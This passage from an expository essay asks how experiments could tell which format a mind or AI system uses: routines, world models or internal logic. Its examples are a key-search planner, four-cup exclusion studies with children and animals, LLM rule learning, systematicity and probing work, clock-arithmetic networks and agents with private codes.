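To find out which format a mind uses, researchers need situations in which the candidates lead to different results. In many everyday situations, they lead to the same one. For example, an agent that finds nothing in a tidy drawer and then tries the coat could be working through a list, comparing probabilities or drawing a strict conclusion.

### What each candidate predicts

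The table below gives predictions for five kinds of test. It assumes a library of fixed routines without probabilities, a world model with a planner, and a logic with strict rules. The last column treats belief and desire as a description of the whole system. If beliefs are instead sentences that a mind stores, the predictions are closer to those for a logic.

| Test | Library of routines | World model | Internal logic | Beliefs and desires |
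|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of known parts | Works if a routine has slots for them | Works if the model has variables for them | Works for any well-formed combination | Works if the agent is competent |
| Replanning after one fact changes | Needs a routine for the change | Changes one value and compares actions again | Changes one formula and derives again | Acts sensibly on the new belief |
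| Spread of an internal edit | To every task that uses the routine | To everything that depends on the variable, by degrees | To every conclusion that needs the formula, all or nothing | No prediction |
| Typical errors | Using a familiar routine where it doesn't fit | Overlooking possibilities that the model leaves out | Certainty about what follows from a false premise | No particular kind |
| Cost of reasoning | Low in familiar cases | Grows with the number of possibilities | Grows with the number of steps | No prediction |

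The cluttered drawer separates some of the candidates. An agent with a fixed list of places, or with the strict rule that a failed search means the key isn't there, goes to the coat next. If our agent goes back to the drawer instead, it has neither the list nor the rule. But the planner would also go back, and so would an agent with the routine "search clutter twice".

A new container can separate those two. Suppose the key is in a sack with probability 0.9 or in the coat with probability 0.1, and someone tells the agent how often a search of the sack misses. The agent has never searched a sack, so it has only this description to go on. If each search takes the same effort, the planner should behave as follows:

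| Stated miss rate | Searches of the sack before trying the coat |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 0 |

In the last case, the planner tries the coat first, although it is 90% sure that the key is in the sack, because one search of the sack has only a 9% chance of finding the key. The routine for clutter would search the sack twice in every case, or once if it doesn't count a sack as clutter. An agent that matches the whole table must have something that works out what to do from a miss rate. This could still be a routine in a library, but then the library contains the probabilistic calculation, as the shed program did.

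Editing the agent's internal state would give more information. Suppose researchers find the state that represents clutter and change it from "cluttered" to "tidy". If the agent runs the routine, it should search once instead of twice, and nothing else need change. If the agent uses a world model, a failed search should also surprise it more, because the probability it assigns to finding nothing falls from 0.55 to 0.145.

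Response times are harder to use because, as in the dispute over mental images, they separate the candidates only if we know which operations the agent performs quickly.

### Four cups and two stickers

Psychologists use a real version of the shed problem, which Josep Call introduced in 2004. An experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, then shows that one cup is empty. Apes, monkeys, dogs, ravens and parrots have all succeeded in choosing the other cup. In *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, Mody and Carey (2016) found that 23-month-olds chose the other cup on 78.5% of trials.

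A child can succeed in at least three ways. One child might reason that the reward is in A or B, that it isn't in A, and so it must be in B. Another might think "maybe A" and "maybe B" separately, cross out A, and search B because it is still a "maybe". A third might just avoid empty cups. Only the first child needs to represent how the two cups depend on each other.

Mody and Carey separated these possibilities with four cups in two pairs. Behind a screen, the experimenter hid one sticker in each pair. A second adult then chose a cup, which was always empty, and the child chose next. A child who reasons by exclusion should choose the other cup in the same pair, because it certainly contains a sticker. A child who uses either of the other methods has no reason to prefer it and should choose it a third of the time. In simpler training trials, the children saw one sticker go into a single cup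 and another go into one of a pair, so they could identify the certain cup without excluding anything. There were 24 children in each age group:

| Age | Chose the certain cup in training | Chose the certain cup by exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

Children chose the empty cup on only 3 of 384 trials, so even the youngest understood that it was empty. Mody and Carey concluded that children aged three and older used the inference, but they found no evidence that the youngest did.

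This conclusion depends on what a child without the concept "or" would do. Brian Leahy and Carey later proposed that young children guess once where each sticker is and treat the guess as a fact. If the guess is wrong, they switch to the other cup in the pair. Such a child always sees two equally good cups, and so chooses the certain one half the time rather than a third of the time. In *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022) found that three-year-olds given a three-container version chose the certain container only about half the time, as this account predicts.

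The four-cup results are less impressive when measured against 50%. The statistics that Mody and Carey report imply that the three-year-olds scored only about one and a half standard errors above 50%, the four-year-olds about two, and the five-year-olds about five. The youngest children's 36% is lower than the one-guess account predicts, so that account doesn't fit all the results either.

A child who guesses once resembles an agent that runs the shed program forward once and forgets that the result was random. *Calculating probabilities from imagined possibilities* compares 40 adults with 31 four-year-olds and finds that many of the children, unlike the adults, seem to estimate probabilities from a single simulation. These children might have a good model of the situation but an incomplete procedure for using it. The four-cup task alone can't distinguish an incomplete procedure from a missing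 logical symbol.

Other studies disagree about when children can reason by exclusion. *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism* reports that younger children benefit from hearing in words that a cup is empty, which suggests that the original task may have hidden some of their ability. Two-year-olds also seemed to show this ability in a modified four-container task. *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* (Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, 2026) replicated that success, but it disappeared in the simpler three-container task and faded when children had more trials with four containers. By contrast, *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* reports that three-year-olds reliably chose the right machine in a game with gumballs.

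In the reverse test, the first cup turns out to contain a sticker, so its partner must be empty and the child should switch to the other pair. *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?* reports that baboons and children under five seemed to infer that B was full when A was empty, but not that B was empty when A was full. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in chimpanzees, which stayed with the pair on only 48% of trials after an empty cup but switched on 85% of trials after a full one.

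An animal could get both kinds of trial right with the fixed rule "stay after an empty cup, switch after a full one". Jones and Call therefore designed control trials with both pieces of food in one pair and none in the other. This reverses the right responses, so an animal that follows the fixed rule will fail.

Even perfect performance would not show which format the child's thought takes. Mody and Carey note that a child could reach the answer with sentence-like formulas or with mental models of the two possibilities. They also discuss a probabilistic explanation, in which the child only becomes more confident that the sticker is in the remaining cup. Against this, they point out that children from three to five chose the certain cup about as often when they had to work by exclusion as when they had seen the sticker go in. But a probabilistic model also predicts this, because Bayes' rule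 gives the remaining cup a probability of exactly 1 if looking into a cup always reveals any sticker inside.

An unreliable search would separate the two. Suppose an adult wearing a thick glove feels inside a deep cup, A, and finds nothing, but would miss the sticker half the time when it is there. The other cup, B, now has a two-thirds chance of containing the sticker. A child who reasons with probabilities should prefer a cup they saw a sticker go into over B, while a child who reasons strictly from "it isn't in A" should be equally happy with either.

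### Learning rules from examples

The four-cup task tests whether people use a particular inference. Another approach is to build complete models of how people learn and compare the models' mistakes with people's. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) did this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using data that Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman published in 2016. People saw small sets of objects that differed in shape, colour and size, guessed which ones were "wudsy", a made-up word, and then saw the right answers. The 112 rules for what counted as "wudsy" ranged from simple ones such as "blue or small" to rules about the whole set, such as "the only blue object".

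Until then, the best account of these data was a Bayesian model that starts with symbols for "and", "or", "not" and similar operations, combines them into rules, and weighs the rules by the evidence. This model is a small version of the proposal that people think in probabilistic programs. The competing account was a language model with no built-in logical symbols.

In the first experiment, the researchers described the objects in words and tested ten language models. Over the last quarter of the objects, the best model, Gemma-7B, was right 84.0% of the time and people 83.5%. Models and people could reach similar accuracy by different methods, so in the second experiment the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rule with each answer. On the simpler rules, its answers agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases, compared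 with 82.4% for the Bayesian model. When the true rule was "blue or green", for example, GPT-4 listed green objects, blue triangles and blue rectangles but left out blue circles. The Bayesian model found "not yellow", which is equivalent because there were only three colours. On the rules about whole sets, GPT-4 never ended with the right rule.

The third experiment compared patterns of error. The Bayesian model's settings had been fitted to human answers, so the researchers also trained Gemma on human answers and tested it on new sequences of objects. Gemma accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how many people called each object wudsy, and fitted people's answers better than the Bayesian model on most rules. A version trained on the correct answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%, so learning the rules was not enough to reproduce human mistakes.

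In the last experiment, the researchers left 20 rules out of the training, and the fit on those rules was not significantly worse. The missing rules shared their parts with the rules that remained. When a rule depended on a new part, such as which colour was in the minority, training on the other rules hardly changed the model's performance. We would expect this pattern from a learner that can recombine familiar logical parts but doesn't easily learn new ones.

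Loo and colleagues conclude that the language model isn't just the Bayesian model in another form, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether it has different logical operations, a different way of searching for rules, or both. The language model also had advantages unrelated to format, since it had learned from a vast amount of human writing and the further training adjusted over 100 million of its parameters, about 2% of the total. The human data for each sequence are averages over about 22 people. Averages can rise gradually even if each person jumps from one definite rule to another, so a model can fit them well even if individuals use quite different processes.

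The trained language model's failure on one rule may be more informative than the averages. It stayed near chance on "same colour as another object", which people and the Bayesian model learned. A learner with variables needs only to compare two objects' colours, but a learner without them might have to list the colours and combinations it has seen. GPT-4's output for this case gave the rule as such a list.

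### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

A system behaves systematically if it handles new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Its representations are systematic if each internal constituent makes the same contribution to every combination it appears in. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, while most tests of neural networks measure only behaviour.

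Even a test of behaviour has to establish that the combinations are new in the relevant way. Vegner and colleagues use three levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner can understand "Mary loves John" if it has met each word in the same position in other sentences. A quasi-systematic learner can do the same inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can also understand a word in a new position, for example as an object after meeting it only as a subject.

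SCAN, a test from 2018, shows why the levels matter. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", and a network must turn each command into a series of actions. One version divides the commands at random into training and test sets. Even with 98% of the training commands removed, each test command without an "and" had appeared in the training set about eight times on average, so this version needs only weak systematicity. In a harder version, the training set includes "jump" only by itself, and the test set includes commands such as "run twice and jump". Other researchers argued that networks could do well on SCAN with simple modelling tricks and no structured representations.

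Failures are ambiguous too. An infant who doesn't look for a hidden toy may have lost interest rather than forgotten that the toy exists. Similarly, one part of a network may represent a sentence systematically while a later part loses the structure before the network answers. Vegner and colleagues therefore want researchers to test a network's behaviour and also examine what happens inside it.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, did both with twelve language models from four families. In one task, a model has to determine whether a sentence still follows when we remove an adjective. "A runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "police arrested an alleged thief" doesn't imply that they arrested a thief. Another task tests whether a model infers that a red car is a red vehicle without also inferring that a small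 elephant is a small animal. The third tests whether it classifies a trenchcoat, but not a turncoat, as a coat.

The models' answers varied a great deal. On the first task, one version of LLaMA-2 scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. But probes of the models' internal activity did better than chance in every model, and their results changed little with larger model size or further training. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode how adjectives and nouns combine but don't always use this information in their answers.

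Part of this gap may have a simpler explanation. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on the task with the elephant. Under the scoring method used, a model gets this score by giving the same answer to every question, if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Some models may therefore have done this, in which case their scores would be weak evidence about whether they can combine meanings.

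A probe could do well on the first task by recognising the word "alleged", without any representation of the whole phrase. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use what the probes detect. The experiments on roles and fillers described earlier come closer to testing representational systematicity, because the researchers changed individual constituents inside the network and predicted the new answers.

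### What a network finds easy to learn

Another test for a structure is whether it helps a network learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned mechanics. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on each planet.

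The researchers call this method an inductive-bias probe, because it measures which conclusions a learner tends to draw from limited data. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law of gravitation should need only a few examples to predict forces in other systems, but the trained network did badly. When the researchers looked for a simple formula that matched its predictions, they didn't find Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. They suggest that the network had learned many rules of thumb, each of which worked for a particular task.

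This is good evidence that the network had no ready-made variable for force, but it is less clear that the network had no world model. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them, and someone who knew only the shape and timing of each orbit could predict positions without thinking about forces. The further training may also have bypassed something useful the network had learned.

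The method would work for the shed key too. We could use a few examples about drawers to teach the agent a new judgement, such as how surprising it is to search a place and find nothing. The agent should soon make sensible judgements about sacks if it has a general variable for miss rates, but it should need new examples about sacks if it has a separate routine for each kind of container.

### Two ways to add on a clock

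Researchers can sometimes tell two algorithms apart by looking inside the network, even when both always give the right answer. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied networks that add two numbers and wrap around to zero at a limit, as hours do on a clock. The networks place the numbers around circles, and the researchers found two ways that networks use these circles to add.

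An ordinary clock face can illustrate the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms. To add 3 and 4, the clock algorithm adds their angles, 90° and 120°, and gets 210°, which is 7 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between 3 and 4. The midpoint lies at 105°, which is half of 210°, so it also identifies the answer.

The pizza algorithm works badly for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, such as 3 and 9 on a clock, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. A network that uses it therefore needs several circles with the numbers in different orders. On any one circle, the pizza algorithm's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while the clock algorithm's does not. The pizza algorithm also uses only the sum of the two positions, so moving either number's internal position slightly has the same effect. In the clock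 algorithm, the effect of moving one number depends on where the other is.

Zhong and colleagues measured these effects and found that small changes in a network's design could shift it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks seemed to combine several procedures. The researchers could compare the algorithms because they knew what effects each would have besides giving the right answer. To test richer kinds of thought this way, someone would first have to work out such effects for each candidate format.

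### What private codes can show

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) tries to infer the format of thought from communication. Zhang trained two artificial agents to meet at a treasure on a five-by-five grid. Each agent could see the treasure and its own position, but not its partner, and could send one of four symbols at each step. In one condition the agents developed their own code, and in the other they had to use a fixed code in which each symbol gave the sender's rough direction from the treasure.

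Agents with their own code took 28.7 steps on average, while those with the fixed code took 43.2, or 50.5% more. A simple test identified the situation from the private symbols only 58% of the time. Zhang argues that if the agents' thinking were language-like, putting it into a human-like code should add few steps. He thinks the large increase suggests that their thinking has some other format, which would be a counterexample to the view that all thought needs a language of thought.

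The experiment itself has problems. Both agents can see the treasure, so each could walk straight to it and wait, which would take at most eight steps and no messages. Both groups took far longer, so the difference between them may reflect how well they had learned the basic task. Zhang also reports that the private code carried 2.6 bits per symbol, although a code with four symbols can carry at most 2 bits per symbol. Two of the symbols made up 77% of the messages, which lowers the maximum to about 1.8.

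The comparison also differs from the thought experiment that motivates it, in which agents with an efficient private code have to switch to a human one. In the simulation, separate groups seem to have learned with each code from the beginning, so no agent had to translate thoughts it already had. The fixed code isn't much like a language either, because its four symbols don't combine. Zhang agrees that a code with compositional structure would be a better test.

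A better experiment would still leave a gap in the argument. Imagine two agents that reason entirely with logical formulas but can send each other only one of four colours. They would probably do much better with a colour code they had chosen for the task than with one imposed on them, even though their thinking is as language-like as possible. The difference in performance measures how poorly the imposed code suits the agents and their task, and a code can suit them poorly for many reasons.

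Communication could provide some evidence if the experiment varied only the structure of the code. Researchers could train agents on a task and then require them to use one of two new codes that carry the same information. One code would have separate symbols for the object and the place, while the other would have an unrelated symbol for each combination of the two. If agents learned the first code from fewer examples and used it correctly for new combinations, they might already be separating objects from places internally. But the code may be easy only for the part of the agent that sends messages, so researchers could then test for the separation directly by editing the agents' internal states.

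### An order of tests

Behavioural tests are a sensible place to start because they are usually easy to run and can rule out several candidates at once. They should use new cases that differ from familiar ones in a way that helps distinguish the candidates, such as the sack with a stated miss rate. If the agent fails such a test even when it is motivated and the task is easy to follow, there is little reason to search inside it for a general calculation of probabilities.

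Once the agent has passed the behavioural test, researchers should use causal intervention. They can look for the states that carry the miss rate or the key's location, change them, and see whether the agent's actions change as predicted. They should restrict in advance how those states can map to the theory's variables, because a flexible enough mapping would make almost any theory succeed.

The last step is to predict what the agent will do in cases that nobody used to find the structure. Suppose the agent searches the drawer in the dark and thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is cluttered. If the agent doesn't find the key there, a planner with the shed model should try the coat next, which has a 54% chance of success, compared with 33% for searching the drawer again. Now suppose that, before looking for the key, the agent learns that an earlier search of the drawer missed a pair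 of glasses. This raises the chance of clutter to 53%. If the agent then fails to find the key in the drawer, it should search the drawer again, which now has a 39% chance of success, compared with 28% for the coat.

A routine triggered by the sight of clutter wouldn't make the agent go back, because the agent still can't see the drawer. A separate routine for finding glasses wouldn't either, because the agent is looking for a key. If the agent goes to the coat anyway, the researchers probably edited something narrower than a model of the drawer in the second step.
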